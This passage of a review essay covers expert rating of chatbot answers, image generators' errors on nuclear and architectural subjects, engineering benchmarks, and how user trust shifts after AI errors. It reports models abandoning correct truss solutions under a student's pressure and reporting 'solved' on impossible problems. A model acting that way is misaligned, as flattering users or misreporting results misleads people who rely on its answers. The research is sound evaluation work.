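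The two versions most often received the same score. If each tie counts as half a win, the original's win rate was 59.9% on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance, so it won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. On HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question, the result was close to chance.

Reviewers agreed that wrong doses and thresholds, such as a blood pressure target set too high, could change a patient's treatment. Yet these were among the errors the criteria caught least often. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score.

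This fault comes more from when the doctors wrote the criteria than from what they knew. Doctors writing criteria beforehand can't list every wrong number that might turn up, though they can notice an absurd dose when they read a finished answer. The criteria did better with errors that doctors could easily foresee, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait and see.

A separate fact check can catch some of the errors that the scores miss. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs with tied scores, had a model split each answer into claims, and searched for evidence on each one. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

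When developers use marking schemes as rewards in training, the training also fails to penalise any errors that the criteria miss. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In mental health it is often harder to say what the right answer is. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers. After practising with the marking scheme together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer without knowing which model had written it. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including possible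 harm, empathy, and "boundaries", which covers how clearly the chatbot explains its limits.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = (variance between answers) / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

An ICC of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269, with values from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. They differed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores were about 0.6 points from the average, and least on answers about ADHD (0.46 points).

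In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and how little information a chatbot has about its user.

The effect was clearest for boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, and was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

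Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies, which no amount of calibration would remove. They are right that the disagreement about boundaries was not simple error, since each psychiatrist applied a clear standard consistently. But the marking scheme added to it. To earn a 4, an answer had to both state the chatbot's role and recommend professional care when needed, and it was unclear how to score an answer that did only one. With two separate yes-or-no criteria, as in HealthBench, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on what each answer contained. They could still have disagreed about how many points a reminder deserves, a real but much narrower difference of opinion.

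For the other qualities, the evidence for competing philosophies is weaker. The ICC is low when raters disagree, but also when the answers are all about equally good. Psychiatrist C's average score for severity of harm was 4.73 out of 5, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. With so little difference between answers, small disagreements can produce a poor ICC. The paper also misreads these scores in one passage, treating high numbers as a sign that psychiatrist C saw more danger, when under its own marking scheme they mean that this psychiatrist saw the least.

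The three may also not represent schools of practice. All use cognitive behavioural therapy and describe their approach as at least partly biopsychosocial, meaning it considers biology, psychology and social circumstances together. Each set of priorities comes from only one person, so it could reflect that person's habits rather than a school. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study doesn't show how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves.

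Comparing pairs of answers, as in preference tuning, would remove part of this disagreement. If psychiatrist C is simply stricter, that strictness applies to both answers and cancels out. Differences in priorities would remain, so psychiatrist B might well choose a warm answer over a more cautious one, while psychiatrist A might choose the cautious one.

### When sympathy is dismissive

Specialists agreed with each other much more in a study of emotional support, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three specialists, a group of crowdworkers and several language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. They rated 21 components of empathy, such as whether the helper asked questions, gave unwanted advice or dismissed the person's feelings.

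The measure was weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between ratings of 1 and 2.

| Raters compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with specialists | 0.60 |
| Crowdworkers with specialists | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the median of its published results for the 21 components is 0.33.

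Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the specialists on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, the helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The specialists considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, and the other three thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that specialists judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, but no two specialists disagreed in this way.

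A model tuned on the crowdworkers' ratings could therefore learn to dismiss people in a friendly tone. But the people who had asked for support gave ratings closer to the crowdworkers' (a median kappa of 0.33) than to the specialists' (0.11) on six of nine measures of how understood or cared for they felt.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may just have been generous. That is possible, but a person is also the best judge of whether they felt understood. The specialists seem better at recognising good listening techniques than at predicting how a particular person will take a message. Whether their ratings make better training data depends on which of these a developer wants to improve.

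Gemini's agreement with the specialists was high overall but low on dismissed emotions, where its kappa with them was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 among the specialists themselves. A developer who replaced the specialists with Gemini to save money would lose the most on one of the errors that lay raters are also worst at catching.

### Teaching a model to judge like a specialist

Tuning requires a model to learn to imitate the specialists' judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals. They counted how often a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave exactly the same score as the specialist.

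Before any training, the model matched the specialist between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the specialist. Training on each specialist's scores raised this to between 22% and 46%. The model came closest on technical validity and did worst on innovativeness, which is harder to judge from the text of a proposal.

The researchers also asked the specialists to write down how they decided. They used model editing, which directly changes selected parts of a model, to add these criteria to a description of the specialist's background. This made the model less accurate for seven of the nine specialists. Lin and colleagues think that much of a specialist's judgement is hard to put into words, and that the specialists may have rationalised their scores afterwards. The method could also explain the result, because developers mostly use model editing to change single facts.

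When specialists scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. A model could not match both sets of scores, however well it imitated the specialists. The paper doesn't give the number of re-scored cases, though, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight.

Written criteria work better for facts. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used detailed criteria to score pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer scored higher 79% of the time, again counting ties as half. Without the criteria that named specific medical facts, this dropped to 66%. A doctor can easily write down the maximum dose of paracetamol, but it is much harder to write down what makes a good reply to a suicidal person.

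### Cost and the choice of specialists

Specialist ratings take a lot of work. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores to cover 360 answers. To adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, Hisada and colleagues needed a specialist to revise each one, two more doctors to check it, and another review to settle disagreements. They saved time by having GPT-5.5 draft the changes. The specialists accepted 80.7% of its criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch, so they could spend most of their effort on checking.

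The adaptation was necessary because good medical advice in one country can be wrong in another. Emergency numbers, guidelines and available drugs differ, so a panel of excellent American doctors could still teach a chatbot to give poor advice in Japan. When the researchers only translated the original criteria into Japanese, the marking model gave a different verdict on 17.7% of the criteria they later modified, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the marking without any changes.

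Specialist raters can be worth paying for even if they often disagree. In the farming example at the start, tuning on lay raters' choices with β = 0.5 raised false answers from 20% to 58%. If specialists replaced those raters and chose the true answer only 60% of the time, tuning would multiply the odds of the false answer by (0.4/0.6)², cutting its share from 20% to 10%. Yet if these specialists made their mistakes independently, two of them would agree just 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is very low by any agreement statistic.

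This works only if the question has a right answer and the specialists don't share a misconception about it. Questions about safe doses, drug combinations and signs of an emergency have right answers, and these are where a patient is least able to spot an error.

Averaging is less helpful when specialists want different things. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of 0.525, and by the standard formula for adding raters, ten psychiatrists would reach

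(10 × 0.269) / (1 + 9 × 0.269) ≈ 0.79

A developer could report this as excellent reliability, but it would mean only that another ten similar psychiatrists would produce much the same average, not that any of them agreed with it. If psychiatrist A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the average is 3. In the marking scheme, a 3 describes a partial disclaimer and slightly bossy advice, which neither psychiatrist reported.

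An average can also hide a warning. If two psychiatrists rate the safety of an answer to a suicidal person as 5 and a third rates it as 1, the average is 3.7, which looks acceptable. The third psychiatrist may have misread the answer, or may have been the only one to notice something dangerous. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the separate scores, asking raters to state their approach before they begin, and having a person review the answers they disagree about most.

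## Nuclear power, buildings and engineering practice

Engineers who disagree about whether a beam will hold can settle the question by calculation, so a tester can often tell a correct engineering answer from a pleasing one without asking anyone which they prefer. Psychiatrists, by contrast, may never agree on the best reply to a troubled person.

Early image generators drew familiar sights such as cooling towers well but got the machinery inside a nuclear plant wrong. The best current language models solve nearly all standard textbook problems but are less reliable when a user objects to correct work or when the problem contains a mistake. None of this research compares a model just before and just after preference tuning.

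### Cooling towers and reactor cores

In *A Comparative Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative AI Models in Scientific Contexts*, Joynt, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried 20 image generators and compared three closely: DALL-E 2, DreamStudio and Craiyon. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, and its results are now dated. Team members with a background in nuclear engineering chose the prompts and judged the images. They gave no scores and picked the best of the three or four images from each run, so the faults they describe are in the generators' better images.

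The image generators handled everyday scenes well, such as rabbits in a field, and general prompts about nuclear power fairly well, but they did much worse with technical prompts. For the general prompt "Wildlife near a nuclear plant", DALL-E 2 drew two ducks with cooling towers behind them. Craiyon's version had steam drifting in opposite directions from neighbouring towers.

| Subject of the prompt | What the three generators drew |
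|---|---|
| Radioactive waste | A crate of what looked like stones, some patterned boxes, and a container with an atom logo |
| Diagram of a reactor core | A round core with meaningless labels, an illegible diagram, and a glowing blue cylinder |
| A worker in the nuclear industry | Only men, one of them in the wrong clothing beside a cooling tower |

Almost every generated image of nuclear power contained a cooling tower. Many nuclear plants have none, because they take cooling water from the sea or a river, and some coal plants have them. Joynt and colleagues suggest that generators draw them so often because the web has more pictures of cooling towers than of other nuclear equipment. Their selection method exaggerated the pattern, because failing to draw cooling towers was one of their reasons for dropping a generator. Midjourney, which they dropped for other reasons, also drew a cooling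 tower when asked for a nuclear power plant.

Cooling towers are a stereotype of nuclear plants more than an ideal, since people who dislike nuclear power picture them too. A rater who knows nuclear plants only from news photographs might still prefer an image with a tower to an accurate image of a plain concrete building by the sea.

The failures with reactor cores look more like a knowledge gap. When the researchers rewrote seven technical prompts to describe appearances, DALL-E 2 improved on three of them. For a pool of spent fuel, it did best when they left out the fuel and asked for a deep, empty pool. It could evidently draw the pool but had not learned what the technical term meant. A simple request was enough to get indoor pig farms from DALL-E 3, whereas naming a reactor part produced nonsense. *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures*,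 a review of image generators in science, describes the same problem of convincing but scientifically implausible pictures for other phenomena missing from the training data.

Other faults, such as garbled lettering and distorted faces, appeared in these generators' images whatever the subject. One prompt called for a control room with the reactor core visible through glass, which is unrealistic because the core of a commercial plant sits inside a thick steel vessel. The researchers noted the missing core in DALL-E 2's revised image as a shortcoming, although leaving it out made the room more realistic.

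### Columns with rules

Each type of classical column has a definition. A Doric capital, the top of the column, is a plain round cushion under a square slab, an Ionic capital has large scrolls, and a Corinthian capital has carved acanthus leaves. A historian can check an image against these definitions without knowing how common each type is, whereas judging whether an image shows a "typical" dairy farm requires statistics on where farmers keep their cows.

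Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, used such rules to test Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney. They gave each system 30 prompts, 20 for building styles and 10 for details such as capitals, and requested four images per prompt. The total of 600 includes four images that Firefly failed to produce. Two architectural historians separately marked each image as accurate or inaccurate, using written criteria for borderline cases, and settled disagreements by discussion.

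On average, 42% of the images were accurate. Imagen 3 did best with 52% and Microsoft Image Generator worst with 32%, but the differences in overall accuracy between systems were not statistically significant. Accuracy depended more on how well known the style or detail was than on which system made the image.

| Type of prompt | Accurate images out of four | All four accurate | None accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
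| Common (15 prompts) | 2.05 | 41% | 35% |
| Intermediate (10 prompts) | about 1.6 | 28% | 42% |
| Rare (5 prompts) | 0.76 | 4% | 64% |

The 1.6 is calculated from the overall average and is not a published figure. For most prompts, a system got all four images right or all four wrong, so someone who tries again after a bad result may well get the same mistake.

The systems got 95% of the Corinthian capitals right but only 5% of the Doric and Ionic ones, and about 60% of the Doric and Ionic images looked Corinthian. A system that put leaves on every capital would get a similar result without being able to tell the three types apart. The high Corinthian score is therefore weak evidence that the systems know the difference. Similarly, ChatGPT's green pastures were accurate for New Zealand only by coincidence.

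Magrill and colleagues found too much ornament throughout, including extra windows, arches and carvings. They suggest that image models learn texture better than overall shape, and that captions in the training data may not distinguish similar forms. Training on ratings from people who like rich detail could have had the same effect. The researchers used default settings, so prompt rewriting may also have added ornament, at least for DALL-E 3. Their experiment cannot separate these causes.

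Some criteria were much looser than the rule for a Doric capital. Mannerism, for instance, had to show "complexity and novelty". The criteria also date Carolingian architecture to the fourth century, apparently by mistake, since Charlemagne's dynasty, which gave the style its name, ruled about 400 years later. The researchers made the images in January 2025, and newer systems may do better.

### What the written tests measure

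It is hard to find studies in which practising structural, civil or nuclear engineers grade chatbots' written answers. The nearest equivalent is *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Its later version tests 11 models, most of them from 2026. Specialists wrote 150 problem templates, such as one for finding the volume of a tank for a chemical reaction, and a program filled each template with 15 sets of numbers.

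The models scored between 81% and 99%. Three specialists, who may or may not have been practising engineers, read 137 wrong answers from four of the models. Each model's most common fault was a calculation error. Wrong formulas and other conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. Calculation errors aren't evidence of missing knowledge, and raters would have no reason to favour them. Two of the models that made mostly calculation errors also improved the most when they reasoned step by step before answering.

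Knowledge gaps may be larger in fields with fewer public documents. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model, 14 past exam papers that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set for trainee reactor operators. The papers test engineering fundamentals, and candidates need 80% to pass. The model answered 51.94% of the 697 multiple-choice questions correctly and passed none of the papers.

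The team then trained the model on 3,577 other questions with step-by-step explanations and let it search official handbooks during the exam. It got 79.77% right and passed 8 of the 14 papers. With handbook search but no extra training, it passed none. This compares the model before and after training on example answers, not preference tuning.

The result suggests that the model lacked some of what operators learn. Hwang and colleagues note that most documents on running reactors are proprietary or hard to find online. But part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the exam, because the training data still contained reworded versions of some exam questions after the team removed exact copies.

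Evidence on whether people mistake fluent engineering answers for correct ones is older and comes from programming. The review *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 got 52% of questions from the programming website Stack Overflow at least partly wrong. Participants often rated the wrong answers highly because the answers were fluent and confident.

### When a student rejects correct work

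Trusses are frameworks of straight bars that hold up many roofs and bridges, and the force in each bar follows from the laws of mechanics. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 200 truss problems in *TrussTutor-Bench*. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of them.

The researchers then showed each model a correct solution with a message from a student who was sure it was wrong. The student claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked the model not to reply that the work looked right. The next table shows results for four of the models. The last column covers only problems the model had solved correctly itself.

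| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed | Correct work rejected after solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% or less | 46.5% | 50.0% |

Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the last column, since the models had already solved those problems. They could also have worked out the correct answer by redoing the calculation, regardless of what the answer key supposedly said.

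Apostolakis and colleagues did not show the models correct work with a neutral question, so some of the rejections may reflect a general habit of finding fault rather than deference to the student. The same habit could have raised scores in another part of the study, where every model found at least 90.4% of planted errors. One type of error was always in step 1 and the other was nearly always in step 2, so a model that found fault with everything could often have named the right step.

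In a spring 2026 statics course at Boston University, 84.2% of students surveyed at the end agreed that they could judge whether an AI's solution was correct, but the survey did not test whether they could.

### Problems that cannot be solved

A model may also accept a false statement in the question. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. Each pair consisted of a solvable problem and a version with a single change that made it impossible. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions included no warning about impossible problems.

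In one pair, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The impossible version adds that a gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and replied "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge reading, calculated an answer and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 concluded from the reading that the end had stayed down.

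Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected version. An engineer reading one of these replies in full would learn about the contradiction, but software that read only the word "solved" would miss it.

Some of these failures come from the software around the model. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9, but solved only 19 of the valid ones, down from 24. Results could also vary between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three early runs but only 12 in a later one. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model in between.

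### A beam with no stated load

A more ordinary difficulty is that users leave out details needed for an answer. In this invented example, a homeowner who wants to remove a wall asks whether a certain steel beam is strong enough to span the 5-metre gap, but doesn't say what the beam has to carry.

An agreeable answer might be, "Yes, that beam is a popular choice for an opening this size and will easily carry a normal floor." A sound answer would be, "That depends on what rests on it. Is there only a floor above, or also a wall or part of the roof?"

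For an evenly loaded beam supported at both ends, the largest bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam, is

M = wL² / 8

Here w is the load on each metre of the beam and L is the span. Suppose this beam can safely take 60 kilonewton-metres (kN·m), with safety margins already included. It can then carry at most 8 × 60 / 5² = 19.2 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, or the weight of about two tonnes.

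| What rests on the beam | Load per metre | Bending moment | Strong enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor | 10 kN | 31 kN·m | Yes |
| A floor and a brick wall upstairs | 22 kN | 69 kN·m | No, about 15% over the limit |

The agreeable answer is right if the beam carries only the floor, but dangerous if it also carries a brick wall upstairs. Its arithmetic is correct, so a program that rechecked the sum would pass it in both cases. A structural engineer would also want to know how far the beam would sag and what its ends would rest on.

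*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls such a request underspecified because the user's meaning is clear but information needed for the answer is missing. A model can still answer confidently by assuming that information without saying so. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether models ask for missing information, treats the best reply as the smallest set of questions that would make the problem solvable. Here, asking only what rests on the beam would help far more than asking ten questions.

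A homeowner comparing the two answers might well prefer the "yes" because it seems complete, though none of these studies tested that. A rater with the formula and the table would have a good reason to choose the answer that asks a question.

### Checking without asking anyone's preference

The mechanics studies have unusually strong reference standards. Yang and Wang solved each problem by two independent methods and kept it only if the results matched to one part in a million. For three of their five types of problem, they also ran OpenSees, a program that simulates how structures behave. Apostolakis and colleagues also solved every truss twice.

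Farming and therapy have no equivalent. Someone has to count grazing cows in person, and psychiatrists can disagree even when they use the same marking scheme.

Engineers can also check a design against a standard. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) describes building codes as legal documents that set specific technical criteria. For example, they typically state what load a bedroom floor must carry, which would supply some of the information missing from the homeowner's question. A tester needs the correct edition for the location. Codes also contain human judgements, because the committees that write them must decide how much risk is acceptable.

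Developers could use such checks as training rewards, as they already do for mathematics and code. But if every training problem has a solution, the model never earns a reward for replying that there isn't one. Yang and Wang cite research with a similar argument about scoring only for accuracy, though they did not test it as an explanation for their results.

### Judgements that a calculation misses

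Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions whose final answers were correct. Their numerical checks caught none of these errors, and four language models acting as judges caught at most about a third. A student who copied one of these solutions would get full marks and then apply the wrong rule to the next problem.

Language models also missed faults when they screened the benchmark's 150 problem templates. They passed 147. Specialists worked through an example of each template by hand, and in the first round 15 of the 147 were rejected by most of their reviewers.

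Calculations also depend on a correct description of the situation. In the gauge problem, the reading is impossible only if the ground is as described. An engineer on site who saw the end of a beam go down when it should have gone up would check the gauge, but would also suspect that the description of the ground was wrong. Rejecting the problem is the correct answer in the test, but an engineer on site would still have to investigate the cause.

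Other decisions have no single right answer even when everyone accepts the numbers. An engineer may have to weigh cost against ease of inspection when choosing between two designs that both meet the code, or decide whether an old bridge needs repairs this year. Practising engineers could disagree about these decisions as much as doctors do about patients, and a model developer would again need their judgement.

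The reactor exam leaves out much of this kind of knowledge. It has no questions on emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant, and human candidates must also pass an operating test and a written exam about their own site. Even a perfect score on the 14 papers would not show how a chatbot would advise an operator during an alarm.

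## What happens to trust when people discover the error

Sheng and colleagues predict a loss of trust in AI and farming, which they call a potential "trust avalanche", but they did not test this prediction. They suggest that this loss of trust could also lead people to eat fewer animal products. For the prediction to come true, people would have to believe the images, find out that they are wrong, and blame both the chatbot and farmers, who had no part in making the images.

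Some of these steps have much better support than others. People overestimate how often chatbots are right, and they rely on an AI less after catching its errors. But in an unfamiliar field, people may never notice the errors. Seeing a real farm also improves some people's opinion of it and worsens others'.

### Trust before anyone finds an error

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States questions that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had answered, along with the model's explanation of each answer. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study also appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025).

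People who read the models' ordinary explanations were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this ability is the AUC, the chance of being more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The readers scored about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

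People were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gets 55% of questions right and a user is 85% confident in every answer. The calibration error is 0.30, close to the 0.29 found for GPT-3.5's users. If the user lowers their confidence to 55% for every answer, the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.5 because their confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who learns to trust a model less can therefore become better calibrated without getting any better at spotting its errors.

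The measured overconfidence may be larger than it would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Users who expected higher accuracy may have been reasonably relying on their experience with easier questions. That wouldn't explain why they were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

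Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The long versions typically had about 60 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better than others, though few participants were likely to be specialists.

Steyvers and colleagues hypothesise that preference tuning may have made the explanations overconvincing, since raters tend to like long, detailed answers. They also suggest that once a model has selected an answer, it may generate text that fits it, which would produce confident explanations even without raters' influence.

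### Errors that nobody notices

People can learn which chatbots to trust if they find out when a chatbot was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. On the first four, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always argued for a wrong one. On the fifth, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some people and for a wrong one with others.

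The table shows how often people accepted the chatbot's answer after these experiences.

| Did people learn the correct answers? | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted a chatbot that had been wrong every time about as much as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues don't treat the ten-point gap in the bottom row as a real preference for the bad adviser. Students who answered the questions without help in an earlier test got 47% right, about what guessing would give, so the questions are a fair stand-in for a field that people know little about.

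The public gets little feedback on whether a model has represented these fields correctly. A farmer who sprays the wrong dose may see the crop suffer, and a programmer can run the code, but someone who asks ChatGPT to draw a pig farm will probably never visit one to check the picture.

Trust can be highest where a chatbot is least accurate. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 10% of cooking questions wrong and a user notices half of these errors, or 5 in every 100 answers. The chatbot gets 30% of pig farming questions wrong, but the user notices only a tenth of these errors, or 3 in every 100 answers. The chatbot will seem more reliable to the user on pig farming, though it makes three times as many errors there.

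High trust is therefore no evidence of accuracy, as laypeople's ratings of medical answers also showed, and nor is a lack of complaints.

### After an AI gets caught

The most detailed evidence on how long the damage lasts comes from a betting game. In Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues' *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then found out if the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

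After the AI had answered ten questions with sensible confidence levels, one group saw it give five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence. The AI then went back to normal. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They also judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group.

Another group saw five correct answers for which the AI stated only 10% to 40% confidence. This harmed people's betting less than the confident errors did, but they still went on to earn only about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for people who saw the confident errors and 5.2 for people who saw neither problem.

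The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

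A single error had no clear effect. After five errors, people's bets were still about 1.5 cents below normal late in the game, although they were judging the AI almost as well as people who had seen no errors. They had become more hesitant than they needed to be. More than five errors lowered bets only slightly further. The results for correct judgements vary too much to show a steady trend.

Bets measure trust imperfectly because people bet on their own verdict. Someone who was certain the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet therefore shows that people felt unable to tell whether the AI was right, which is not quite the same as believing it less.

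Reactions outside the laboratory seem to vary more. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experience with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Some had never heard of hallucinations before the survey. One, after seeing the survey's example, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Unchanged trust is harder to interpret, because people who already expected mistakes have no reason to trust a model less after seeing one.

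How people learn of an error also matters. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew itself, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when the correction came from the expert chatbot (4.79) or the web page (4.76). The statistical tests appear to cover only 102 of the 120 people.

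Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. Their comparison between the groups is sound, but they didn't measure trust before the error or include a group that saw no error, so Drew may have lost some trust in every group. People who discover the truth about farms are more likely to do so through a documentary or a visit than through ChatGPT, so the lower scores from the groups without self-correction are the better guide.

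Research on robots also finds partial recovery. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a construction robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed to deliver materials, then rose to 65.6 after it apologised and displayed a sad face. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust recovered further if the robot explained itself. But an apology does not make a robot more reliable. If a chatbot's apology restores trust and its answers do not improve, users may again rely on it more than its accuracy warrants.

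### From farms to other subjects

ChatGPT users who find one mistake about pigs might also start to doubt its advice on medicine or travel. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this carry-over with 240 people, who used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

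If the same relationship holds when people discover errors, someone who lowers their estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy on farming by 30 points would start 9 to 12 points lower on the next subject. The true carry-over may be smaller, because some of the link could come from people who rate AI highly whatever the task.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that a rational user would reset their expectations for each new task. That seems too strict, because errors in one field are some evidence of how reliable a system is with facts in general, even though a chatbot that is excellent at grammar can be very poor at agriculture. Trust gained from good experiences also carries over, which may be the greater danger for unfamiliar fields. Someone who has watched a chatbot fix their grammar perfectly may be just as confident in its answers about pig farming.

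People also changed their estimates slowly within each task, at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a user believes an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. It then gets only four of the next ten right. Under Bayes' rule, the new estimate should be (8 + 4) / (10 + 10), or 60%. A user who updates half as much would estimate 70%. Discovering a few errors would therefore probably weaken misplaced trust without removing it.

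Biswas and colleagues also describe studies suggesting that distrust can spread between systems. Richardson and colleagues found that people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who had seen one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they did with humans. An error in ChatGPT's images could therefore also reduce trust in other companies.

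Evidence on specialists is thin. Jones and colleagues found that true claims persuaded people more than false ones only if people were already very confident of their own answer, so knowing a subject may help people tell the two apart. But there seems to be no experiment comparing how specialists and laypeople react to the same exposed error. A pig farmer would immediately notice a wrong description of a pig farm and could take it as a warning about subjects the farmer knows less well. If loss of trust carries over to other subjects as modestly as in Biswas's experiment, the farmer would largely ignore that warning.

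### Whether farmers would get the blame

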